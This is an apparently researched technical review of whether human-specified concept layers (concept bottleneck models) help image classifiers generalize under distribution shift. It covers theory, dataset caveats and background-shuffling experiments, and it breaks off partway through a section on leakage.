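# Do human-specified concept layers improve out-of-distribution generalization?

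## What is a concept layer, and what counts as better generalization?

A concept layer is a layer inside a neural network in which each unit represents one property that people have a name for. For example, a network that grades the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray would ordinarily compute the grade directly from the pixels. With a concept layer, it first estimates how narrow the joint space is, whether there are bone spurs, and a few other properties that radiologists look for, then computes the grade from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these networks their name, usually shortened to CBMs. Systems for recognizing faces and animals had already used the same two steps around 2009, but end-to-end networks later overtook them in accuracy.

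A radiologist can read such a layer to see what a grade is based on, and can overrule an estimate that looks wrong. A third hope is that a network that has to predict the grade from concepts such as bone spurs and joint space might learn fewer quirks of its training data, such as those of one hospital's X-ray machine, and so perform better when the data change. Researchers call this better out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. Whether it happens depends a good deal on what "concept layer" and "better" mean, since both terms cover several different things.

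### An encoder and a predictor

Let x be the input, c a list of k concept values, and y the answer. The concept encoder g maps the input to k concept scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to the answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

All the information f receives about x must come through ĉ. In the X-ray task, k is 10 and y is a grade from 0 to 3. Concept accuracy measures how well ĉ matches c, and task accuracy measures how well ŷ matches y. Training requires images labeled with both concepts and answers, but the trained model needs only the image.

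Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values, g learns from the images, and the two meet only afterwards. The predictor then has to work with the encoder's imperfect estimates, which differ from the clean values it learned on. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's actual outputs, so that f can adjust to the encoder's typical errors. Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing

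$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where the first term is the error on the answer, the second is the error on the concepts, and the weight λ sets the exchange rate between them. As λ goes to zero the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes a standard network that happens to have a narrow layer. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, the error on the answer can pull a unit some way from the property it stands for, if that helps the final prediction. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for X-rays and λ = 0.01 for a bird-identification task, in each case taking the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. (The two numbers are not comparable, because the tasks use different loss functions.) When they tried 0.01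 on the X-rays, the units drifted far enough from their names that putting in the true concept values made the grades slightly worse.

### What passes through the layer

A soft concept layer passes on continuous numbers, for instance 0.83 for "bone spur". A hard layer would round this to 1 first. The form of the numbers passed to f can affect accuracy. In their bird classifier, Koh and colleagues fed f the raw scores, before converting them to probabilities between 0 and 1. When they fed it the probabilities instead, the error rate rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspect this is because optimization became harder.

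Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed, give each concept a whole vector. For concept i the network computes two vectors from the image, one for the case that the concept is present and one for the case that it is absent. It also computes a probability of presence, and mixes the two accordingly:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

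With vectors of length m, the label predictor f receives k·m numbers, compared with k in a plain CBM. The user sees only the k probabilities. Since both vectors depend on the image, f can receive quite different vectors for two photographs with the same probability for "black wing".

Other designs are open about the extra information and add a side channel, a path from the input to the label predictor that goes around the named concepts. The predictor then computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is some unconstrained summary of the input. The motive is that concept lists are usually incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the requirement for completeness as

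$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0,$$

which means that once the concept values are known, the input holds almost nothing further about the answer. A list without "scales" fails this test if one of the answers is "reptile".

An incomplete set of concepts can severely limit accuracy. PartImageNet, for example, has only 40 coarse body-part concepts for 158 classes. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that even a classifier given the true concept values reaches only about 12% task accuracy on this dataset. Hard CBMs got 9 to 10%, soft CBMs and CEMs 71 to 75%, and an ordinary network 77%. The soft models can only have exceeded 12% by using information that the concept names do not express, which the literature calls leakage. "Concept layer" therefore covers both models whose answers depend on the named properties and models that mostly bypass them, and evidence about one kind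 may not apply to the other.

### Where the concepts come from

In the original setting, people choose the concepts and label the images. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) says this approach gives the most control over what a unit means, but lists the cost of annotation as a drawback.

A language model can also propose the list of concepts, with less human work. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing each class, things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They removed phrases over 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name or to one another, and phrases that matched nothing in the training images. They scored the rest with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space,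 where the similarity between two vectors measures how well a phrase fits an image. They then trained the concept layer to track those scores and deleted any concept it could not track well enough. The resulting model reached 74.3% accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network.

Concept lists from a language model seem about as useful for classification as lists from people. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), GPT-3's concepts beat concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia when there was one training image per class, and trailed them by less than a point on average when there were more. But nobody in this pipeline checks whether an image shows a bone spur, so the unit named "bone spur" responds to whatever CLIP associates with those words.

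Discovery methods use an algorithm to find recurring patterns, which are named later, if at all. DCBM, one of the models tested in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026), clusters small crops of the training images and treats each cluster as a concept. The more recent *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a compact set of features from a pool that an unsupervised method has extracted from a frozen network. Alshami and colleagues class both CLIP-scored and discovered concepts as "unsupervised" because neither needs concept labels. To study human-specified concepts, this report instead groups human labels with language models' lists, because only these fix the vocabulary in words before training starts. Discovered concepts are useful here mainly as a comparison.

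### The bird dataset behind most of the results

Much of the evidence on concept layers comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker with no particular expertise in birds marked which of 312 attributes were present. The marks are noisy, since some workers would call a belly red where others would call it rufous.

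Koh and colleagues cleaned up the attribute labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts. Most later work uses this version.

Because of the vote, all photographs of a species share one list of concept labels, including photographs in which the wing is out of view and photographs of females that look nothing like the males. This matters for generalization because a model can score perfectly on the concepts by recognizing the species and recalling its list. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these class-level labels with the crowdworkers' original marks and found that the two agreed on only about 82%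 of image–concept pairs. They also trained classifiers on the original marks alone, and the best identified the species 37.5% of the time. They stress that the marks are too noisy for that figure to be a strict ceiling. Still, reported CBM accuracies on CUB are regularly above 70%, so some of that accuracy must come from evidence the crowdworkers didn't record in each photograph.

The X-ray data are better in this respect because they have instance-level labels, a separate set for each image. However, radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in patients who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else.

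### The price on familiar data

Before asking what a concept layer does under shift, it helps to know what it costs without one. Koh and colleagues measured this on test data of the same kind as the training data:

| Model | Birds: share misclassified | X-rays: root-mean-square error in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.418 |
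| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.441 |
| Multitask network | 0.162 | 0.425 |

The multitask network in the last row learns the same concepts from the same labels, but as a side task, so its answer does not have to pass through them. On birds, it beat the standard network by 1.3 points and the joint bottleneck by 3.7. Training on the concept labels helped there, but routing the answer through the concepts hurt more than the labels helped. On X-rays, the bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard network and about as well as the multitask one.

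If a CBM beats a standard network on unfamiliar data, the reason could be routing predictions through concepts or training on additional labels, and we can't tell which without a multitask control.

Since 2020, concept models have mostly closed their accuracy gap with black-box networks on bird images. Using a ResNet50 image network in every model, Alshami and colleagues report 70 to 74% accuracy on the CUB bird dataset for six concept models and 73% for a black-box network. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the named concepts account for all of that improvement.

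### Four ways for the data to change

Distribution shift means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and the different kinds of shift are largely unrelated.

A spurious correlation can change between training and testing. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which very few blond people are men. A network trained on it to detect blond hair typically learns to use gender as well, and then fails on blond men. Because an average can hide this failure, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup fares worst. The best-known test for concept models also changes a spurious correlation. Koh and colleagues tied each bird species to a type of background and reshuffled the pairs at test time, and CBMs made fewer errors than a standard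 network.

The input can also degrade while the scene stays the same. Zhang and colleagues applied ten corruptions to images, including Gaussian noise, fog and random pixel dropout, at five levels of severity. The bird's wing is still black, but the encoder may no longer detect that.

A new domain changes many things at once, and most of them are hard to list. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images come from a fourth, where staining and sample collection may differ.

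Last, concepts seen in training can appear in new combinations. SUB, a test that Alshami and colleagues include in their benchmark, consists of synthetic bird images in which one attribute is replaced with another that the species does not normally have.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) follows earlier work in using a coarser division between correlation shift, where spurious links in the training data weaken or reverse, and diversity shift, where test data come from regions of the input space that the training data never covered. Corruptions and new hospitals are mostly diversity shift. SUB fits neither category cleanly because it breaks a correlation among the concepts themselves.

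Success on one kind of shift is a poor predictor of success on others. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes such as noise was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural differences in photographs.

### Three readings of "better"

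In an invented example, a standard network gets 88% accuracy on familiar data and 73% after a shift, while a concept model gets 78% and 70%. The concept model generalizes better if we measure the drop in accuracy (8 points versus 15), but worse if we measure accuracy on the shifted data (70% versus 73%). Papers on concept models use both measures, so a reader who doesn't check which one a paper uses can draw the wrong conclusion.

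The drop alone is a poor guide, because a model that guesses at random loses nothing under any shift. Taori and colleagues deal with this by asking how a model compares with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the familiar test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. From many standard networks they estimate a baseline β, the shifted accuracy that usually goes with a given familiar accuracy. Effective robustness is then

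$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

If standard networks with 78% accuracy on familiar data usually get 64% on the shifted set, the hypothetical concept model has an effective robustness of +6 points. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with the modification and the same model without it, which here is −3 points. They say a useful modification should be positive on both measures. That seems the right standard for concept layers too, though someone choosing between two models for a clinic only needs to compare their accuracy on the shifted data.

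Many recent concept models use CLIP, so the fair baseline for them is an ordinary classifier on the same CLIP features. A win over an older network may only reflect CLIP's much larger training set. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that CLIP's apparent advantage in effective robustness shrinks when the in-distribution test sets cover what each model was trained on.

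The third reading is accuracy after a person corrects a few concept scores at test time and f recomputes the answer. If the corrections raise the invented concept model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it beats the standard network, which has no concept scores to correct. This comparison is uneven because only the concept model gets expert help. It also assumes that the person's corrections are right, as Koh and colleagues did when they simulated the expert with the dataset's own labels. Finally, it assumes that a corrected score affects f the way its name suggests, even on shifted inputs, but leaked information can prevent this.

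## Why might named concepts help when the data changes?

The main reason to expect concept layers to help under distribution shift is that the link between concepts and labels may stay the same when the images change. A crow has black wings in any photograph, whatever the background, lighting or camera. If that link holds, a model that predicts species from the concepts alone should be unaffected by changes in the rest of the image.

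Research on OOD generalization has a more general version of this idea. Call each setting that data come from, such as a hospital, an environment e. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states the usual premise, which it credits to work by Peters and colleagues in 2016 and Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019. There is some representation Φ of the input for which

$$P^e(Y \mid \Phi(X)) = P(Y \mid \Phi(X)) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

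In other words, once Φ(X) is known, the odds of each answer are the same wherever the data came from. Methods such as invariant risk minimization look for Φ by comparing several training environments. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) recounts a 2021 result that the constraints in invariant risk minimization can allow predictors that rely on features of the environment and fail once the environment changes enough. With a concept layer, people propose Φ themselves by naming the properties they think matter. One training environment is then enough, but nothing in the training checks whether they chose well.

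### Four conditions

If the concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the answer, then

$$P^e(y \mid x) = \sum_c P^e(y \mid c)\, P^e(c \mid x).$$

The concept encoder estimates the last factor and the label predictor estimates the one before it. For the model to stay right in a new environment, four things have to hold:

- The concept list is complete.
- The encoder still recognizes the concepts after the shift.
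- The relation between concepts and label stays the same.
- Nothing except the named concepts passes through the layer.

When all four conditions hold, the best rule stays the same. Average accuracy can still change, because the new data may contain more hard cases.

**Completeness** is an assumption behind CBMs, as *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) states. Under shift, it has to hold on the new data too. Wing color and beak shape might separate all the bird species in one region but fail in another, where two species differ only in size. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) tries to build this requirement into the definition. It calls a concept set complete if some classifier on top of the concept scores gives the same distribution of predictions in the old and new domains. Taken literally,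 this is too weak, since a classifier that always predicts "crow" satisfies it. The paper's explanation of the definition is more useful, because it says that one mapping from concept scores to labels should work in both domains.

**Recognition.** If the encoder misses a black wing in fog, a perfect label predictor receives the wrong value. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, put a limit on this kind of error. They study models that add a concept layer to a frozen network and often learn the concepts from a different dataset than the one used for the task. Adapting a theorem from earlier work on moving between domains, they get

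$$\text{error}_{\text{task}} \le \text{error}_{\text{concept data}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

Both errors measure mistakes in predicting the concepts. The term d reflects how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of images apart, Ω allows for finite samples, and λ is the error of the best single encoder for both sets. If "striped" means the same thing in both sets, λ should be negligible and d becomes the main concern. But this is only an upper bound, so a large d doesn't always mean a large error. For example, new backgrounds can make the two sets very easy to tell apart without reducing the accuracy of an encoder that looks only at wings.

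**The relation between the concepts and the label must stay stable.** Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may go with arthritis without causing it, and point out that a CBM can still exploit the correlation. Its predictions can then go wrong when the correlation changes. Suppose that 80% of patients with arthritis have swelling and 20% of other patients do. In a clinic where half the patients have arthritis, a patient with swelling has an 80% chance of arthritis. In a clinic where a tenth of them do, the chance is about 31%. Even if the encoder detects swelling perfectly in both clinics, a label predictor trained in the first will be far too confident in the second. Chen and Zhao exclude such cases by assuming that attributes can influence the label but never the reverse. The X-ray concepts are less likely than swelling to have this problem, because radiologists use features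 such as bone spurs to assign the grade.

A narrow concept layer can carry far more information than its concept names suggest. Schmalwasser and colleagues show this with "concepts" that are meaningless random mixtures of a network's activations. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, m or more random mixtures are generally enough to reconstruct them, and a suitable label predictor can then reproduce the original network's answers exactly. Such a model has a concept layer but keeps any shortcuts the original network had. Real concept scores are not random, but they can leak information about the background in a similar way.

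In practice, an incomplete list of concepts also makes this last condition less likely to hold, because the more the list leaves out, the more training rewards a leak.

### Four species, four backgrounds

Why would an encoder learn wing color and not the background that goes with it? Koh and colleagues answer that several species share each concept, so the concept turns up in front of several backgrounds during training. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Four species are equally common, and each has its own background:

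| Species | Background in training | Black wing | Long beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | forest | yes | yes |
| B | beach | yes | no |
| C | street | no | yes |
| D | meadow | no | no |

Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Forest and species A always occur together, so their correlation is 1. Forest appears in a quarter of the photographs and black wings in half, and every forest photograph shows a black wing. The correlation between forest and black wing is therefore

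$$\frac{\tfrac14 - \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12}{\sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34}\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

The correlation between black wings and species A is also 0.58, so the forest is a better single cue than the wing for a standard network learning to recognize species A. For an encoder learning to recognize black wings, the wing is the better cue, because no single background has a correlation above 0.58 with black wings.

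The effect grows with the number of classes. If m out of n equally common species share a concept, the correlation between the concept and one of their backgrounds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

If 200 species are equally common, a cue that appears in every image of one species and in no others has a correlation of 0.31 with a concept which that species shares with nine others, and 0.12 with one it shares with 49 others. Ten species per concept is the fewest that Koh and colleagues allowed when they filtered the CUB attributes. If no other species has the concept, the correlation is 1 and the concept gives no protection against the cue.

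However, the combination of backgrounds still determines each concept exactly. In the example, a bird has black wings if and only if it is in a forest or on a beach. An encoder that detects only the background, using "forest or beach" for the black wing and "forest or street" for the long beak, makes no mistakes in training. Given a photo of species A in the street, this encoder outputs no black wing and a long beak. The label predictor then predicts species C, which was the species in the street during training and is the correct label for those concept values.

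So sharing concepts makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't rule it out. How much harder depends partly on things the correlations don't capture, such as how much easier it is for a network to detect a forest than a wing. The way CUB is labeled also weakens the protection. All photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so any background that identifies the species also identifies its concepts. If each photograph were labeled separately, a forest photograph with the wing out of view would be labeled "no black wing", and the background rule would make errors in training.

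Koh and colleagues say that robustness depends on the choice of concepts and on the shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. Their experiment with reshuffled backgrounds tests concepts in a setting where they are likely to help.

### Learning from fewer examples

A separate theoretical argument for concept layers is that they can make better use of limited training data. Koh and colleagues derived this for a simple linear setting. The input has d independent, normally distributed components. Each of the k concepts is a linear combination of these components plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a linear combination of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². An independent bottleneck fits one regression from input to concepts and another from concepts to label, while the standard model fits a single regression from input to label.

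Their measure is excess error, the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n goes to infinity,

$$\frac{\text{excess error of bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of standard model}} \le \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}.$$

The standard model estimates d coefficients from data with both concept and label noise, so its excess error is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. In the bottleneck model, label noise affects only the k coefficients of the label predictor, so its excess error is at most about (dσ_C² + kσ_Y²)/n.

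With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and σ_Y² = 1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error if σ_C² is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label (σ_C² = 1), this bound rises to about 0.5. It never exceeds 1 because the setup assumes a complete concept list. The bottleneck also gets concept labels that the standard model doesn't.

This partly holds in practice. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as a standard model trained on all of it. But the bound is about how many examples a model needs when training and test inputs come from the same distribution. With enough examples, both models converge on the same predictor. The bound gives no reason to expect their performance to diverge when the data change.

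### Which concepts to choose

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, try to cover both sample efficiency and shift in one theory. They treat a concept as a function that gives each input a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and they ask when adding such a function to a list is worthwhile. Let R_n be a model's expected loss after training on n examples. They require two properties:

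- Expressiveness: above some number of examples N₀, the longer list gives a lower loss than the shorter one.
- Model-aware inductive bias: up to some number N₁, which is at least N₀, the model with the longer list beats the model without a concept layer.

The word "model-aware" is there because a concept that helps one kind of predictor may be useless to another. For example, a property that separates two concentric groups of points may not help a linear predictor.

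Their first theorem is about models that represent each concept as a direction in an embedding space, such as CLIP's, and predict the label linearly from the concepts. It assumes that embeddings spread equally in all directions and that the label is an exact linear function of them. Under these assumptions, a short list of concepts helps when examples are few, provided that it captures most of the label function, but whatever the list misses matters more as examples accumulate. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fit this pattern, with shorter lists doing better below about 100 training images and longer lists doing better above about 200.

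The direction of this result is believable, but the formula is unreliable because its proof replaces the pseudoinverse of a product of two matrices with the product of their pseudoinverses in reverse order, which is not valid in general. For example, with 1,000 dimensions, ten concepts that fully capture the label function, and ten noise-free examples, ordinary least squares recovers the label function exactly, so the loss is zero. The formula instead gives an improvement of about 1% over the model without concepts.

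The theorem on robustness deals with confounders, hidden factors that affect both the image and the label. If most of the dogs in a dataset are outdoors and most of the cats indoors, the setting is a confounder. The theorem treats each confounder z_j as a direction in the embedding space too. For a linear predictor that uses a single concept c, it says that the bias in the fitted weight satisfies

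$$\lVert \text{Bias} \rVert \propto \big\lVert (\langle c, z_1\rangle, \ldots, \langle c, z_k\rangle) \big\rVert.$$

The bias vanishes only if the concept is at right angles to every confounder. The researchers advise leaving out concepts that resemble the setting, and in their own test on cats and dogs they checked by hand that the list contained no environment concepts. The listed concepts were still not at right angles to "indoor" and "outdoor". The average norm of their projections onto those two was 0.80, compared with 1.65 for similarity among the concepts, so the theorem would predict that the bias shrinks but does not vanish.

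This guarantee is narrow. The proof uses the angle between two directions to measure how strongly the two scores correlate in the data, which is correct only if the embeddings spread equally in all directions. When most of the dogs in the training set are outdoors, "floppy ears" and "outdoors" correlate whatever the angle between the phrases, so the proof doesn't cover the very situation in which someone would want the guarantee. The theorem also takes the concept scores as given. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar separately consider noisy scores and note that noise in one concept shrinks its own weight and distorts the weights of the others. If the noise has the same variance as the concept, the concept's weight falls by half.

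They also offer an informal reason to prefer human concepts over other compact representations. People have experienced the world under many different conditions, so their concepts are unlikely to depend on the quirks of one dataset. This seems right for "floppy ears". But "outdoors" is also a human concept, as they acknowledge, so someone still has to judge which named concepts will keep their relation to the label when the data changes.

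### Right concepts, wrong rule

Even when the concepts are well chosen and every training image has correct labels for all of them, the label predictor can still learn the wrong rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, and the test pairs are all even–odd. A model can get every training pair right by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second from the first. In training, a difference of 0 always means an even sum and a difference of 1 always means an odd one. On the test pairs the difference is −1, which never occurs in training.

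They trained a CBM on this task with different kinds of supervision and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions:

| Supervision | F1 on familiar pairs | F1 on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels, and label predictor also trained on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels and concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All of these | 0.97 | 0.97 |

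Concept labels helped a lot, but the model was still wrong on most of the shifted data. Only training the label predictor directly on true concept values, much as in an independent bottleneck, closed the gap. Even then, the predictor scored only 0.69 on new pairs when given the true digits, so it had not fully learned the intended rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove conditions under which training without concept labels is guaranteed to recover both the right concepts and the right rule, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Each input must determine its concepts, and the concepts must determine the label. The label predictor must not be more confident about a blend of two concept values that call for different answers than about either value alone. No unintended pairing of concepts and rule can fit the training data perfectly. This last condition is very hard to meet. For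 the sum task with digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 unintended solutions when the rule is fixed in advance and about 100,000 when the model has to learn it. Full concept labels exclude the wrong concepts, but when two concepts are strongly correlated in training, the label predictor can use either one.

One response is to tell the model which concepts cause the label. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts in a causal graph, which an algorithm derives from the data and a language model then corrects. They tested this on colored digits, where the label is whether the digit is odd. All odd digits were green in training, and all even digits were green at test time. The language model correctly removed the link from color to label, but the new model still failed on the test images, like the others, because its encoder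 had learned to rely on color. The corrected graph helped only when the researchers supplied the true digit, which raised accuracy to about 90%, a larger improvement than any other model showed.

This theory all concerns changes in things that the concept list leaves out. When the named properties themselves change, a concept layer may make a model more sensitive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used an image generator to alter bird pictures, either by small moves in the generator's internal space or by flipping some of 15 named attributes. The concept model changed its answer more often than a standard network at every strength of both alterations, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference at five flipped attributes was statistically significant. This difference is not necessarily a defect, since a bird with five different attributes may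 well be a different species. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, neither model changed its answers much.

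## Do concept layers protect against misleading image backgrounds?

Concept layers seem to help somewhat. When the background no longer matches the label as it did in training, networks that predict human-labeled concepts first usually make fewer mistakes than ordinary networks. They still make many, though, and it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the layer or the extra labels.

The central experiment uses TravelingBirds, a dataset that Koh and colleagues built from CUB. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. In the training set, each species was paired with its own randomly chosen type of place. For the test set, they shuffled the pairs, so black-billed cuckoos might appear on forest paths in training and in coffee shops at test. This is harsher than removing the background, because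 each test background belonged to a different species during training, so a network that used only the background would get almost every image wrong.

The table gives the share of species and concepts that each model got wrong, next to the errors on ordinary CUB photographs:

| Model | Species error, ordinary | Species error, shuffled | Concept error, ordinary | Concept error, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
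| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Multitask network | 0.162 | not run | – | – |

The bottlenecks beat the standard network by 13 to 15 points on the shuffled backgrounds, far more than the variation between training runs. They did this despite being worse on ordinary photographs, so they aren't simply better bird classifiers. But they were still wrong about half the time. Compared with the ordinary photographs, they lost about a third of their accuracy, while the standard network lost more than half. (These losses are approximate, because the ordinary and shuffled columns come from models trained on different images.)

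A concept error of 0.07 is consistent with a species error of 0.48 because the concept error is an average over 112 concepts, most of which are absent from any given bird. Even a model that called every concept absent would have a fairly low concept error. Both errors roughly doubled.

Concept errors also come in clusters. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested a design that learns how concepts relate to one another and to the labels. It reports that, on TravelingBirds, the design predicted 94.5% of concepts correctly and got all 112 right in 41.6% of images. If errors struck each concept independently, only about 0.2% of images would have no errors. The other 58% of images average 10 or 11 wrong concepts each. Some of this clustering may come from the design, which favors consistent combinations of concepts. Clustering would also be expected if the encoder mistakes the background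 for evidence about the species and gets many of that species' concepts wrong at once.

Koh and colleagues call their test a toy experiment, and its design favors concept layers. Each background goes with exactly one species, while many species share each concept, and all the concepts describe the birds rather than the backgrounds. The researchers caution that the result could be different with an arbitrary list of concepts.

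### The missing multitask network

Koh and colleagues left the multitask network out of their later experiments because users can't correct its concepts, so they report no error rate for it on shuffled backgrounds. Without that result, we can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of the concept labels, which the standard network was trained without.

The multitask network's error is hard to guess. Learning to predict wing color and beak shape might make the whole network rely more on the bird. But the background identifies the species perfectly in training, and a multitask network can still use it to predict the species. An error near 0.63 would suggest that routing predictions through the concepts made the difference, and an error near 0.48 would suggest that training on concept labels did.

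### Coop-CBM and colored backgrounds

A 2023 model called coop-CBM came close to supplying this control. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, added a second output to a concept bottleneck that predicts the label directly from the image features. This auxiliary output h shares all but its last layer with the concept encoder g. The final label predictor f still receives only the concepts. The training loss is

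$$\alpha L_C(g(x), c) + \beta L_Y(h(x), y) + L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \gamma L_{\text{orth}}.$$

The first three terms penalize errors in the concepts, in the auxiliary label and in the final label. The optional last term, the concept orthogonal loss, acts on the shared features. It rewards similar features for images that agree on a concept and features at right angles for images that disagree:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = (1 - d_1) + \lambda\,|d_2|,$$

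where d₁ is the cosine similarity between images that agree and d₂ the similarity between images that don't.

For their background test, they placed CUB birds on plain colored backgrounds and gave each species a random color. The color matched the species in 80% of the training images, in 80% of one test set and in 30% of another. They ran a similar test on CelebA portraits, where the task was to tell men from women and blond hair was a misleading cue for "woman". The table shows accuracy in percent:

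| Model | Birds, 80% match | Birds, 30% match | Faces, familiar | Faces, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 86.9 | 27.7 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1 | 30.9 | 93.8 | 76.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 81.2 | 30.8 | 93.8 | 76.1 |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6 | 32.9 | 94.7 | 80.1 |
| CEM | 84.0 | 34.0 | 95.2 | 81.0 |
| Coop-CBM | 84.9 | 35.4 | 95.4 | 81.3 |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 85.8 | 36.2 | 95.9 | 82.0 |

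As in TravelingBirds, all the concept models beat the standard network on the shifted birds, but by much smaller margins. The independent bottleneck gained 3 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty, and the best model gained 8.5. The absolute scores are also poor. A network given only the color, and able to tell all the colors apart, would score about 80% on the first test set and 30% on the second. The best concept model scored only 6 points above that on the second.

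The ranking of the concept models doesn't fit well with the theory that strict routing protects them. Independent and sequential training keep the label error from changing the concepts, so these two models should benefit most, but they gained the least on birds and nothing on faces. The result on faces may have a simpler explanation. Hair color is one of CelebA's standard attributes, and if "blond hair" is on the concept list, the misleading cue can pass through the layer as one of the concepts.

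Coop-CBM's auxiliary output is a multitask network that is trained on the same concept labels and can use the background. Its accuracy on the shifted images would have been a useful comparison, but Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report only the final predictor's accuracy.

They also tested image corruptions such as blur, snow and fog. On corrupted bird images, the full model beat the standard network by 1.6 points (64.9% against 63.3%), but it was already 1.8 points ahead on clean images. The full model therefore seems to be a somewhat better classifier, with no extra robustness. In a third test they added noise to the concept values, which a standard network doesn't have, so the two can't be compared.

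### Same labels, different layers

Some later experiments give every model the same concept labels and vary how much other information can reach the label predictor. They test part of the routing explanation, but they can't replace a multitask control.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained several concept models on TravelingBirds, including ProbCBM, a probabilistic CBM that also estimates how uncertain each concept is. With the complete concept list and no human corrections, ProbCBM was more accurate on the shifted images than their own model, MixCEM, although MixCEM did better when concepts were missing. They suggest that ProbCBM does well because it builds on concept vectors that are the same for every image, which gives the background less opportunity to influence the answer. A CEM computes new vectors for each image.

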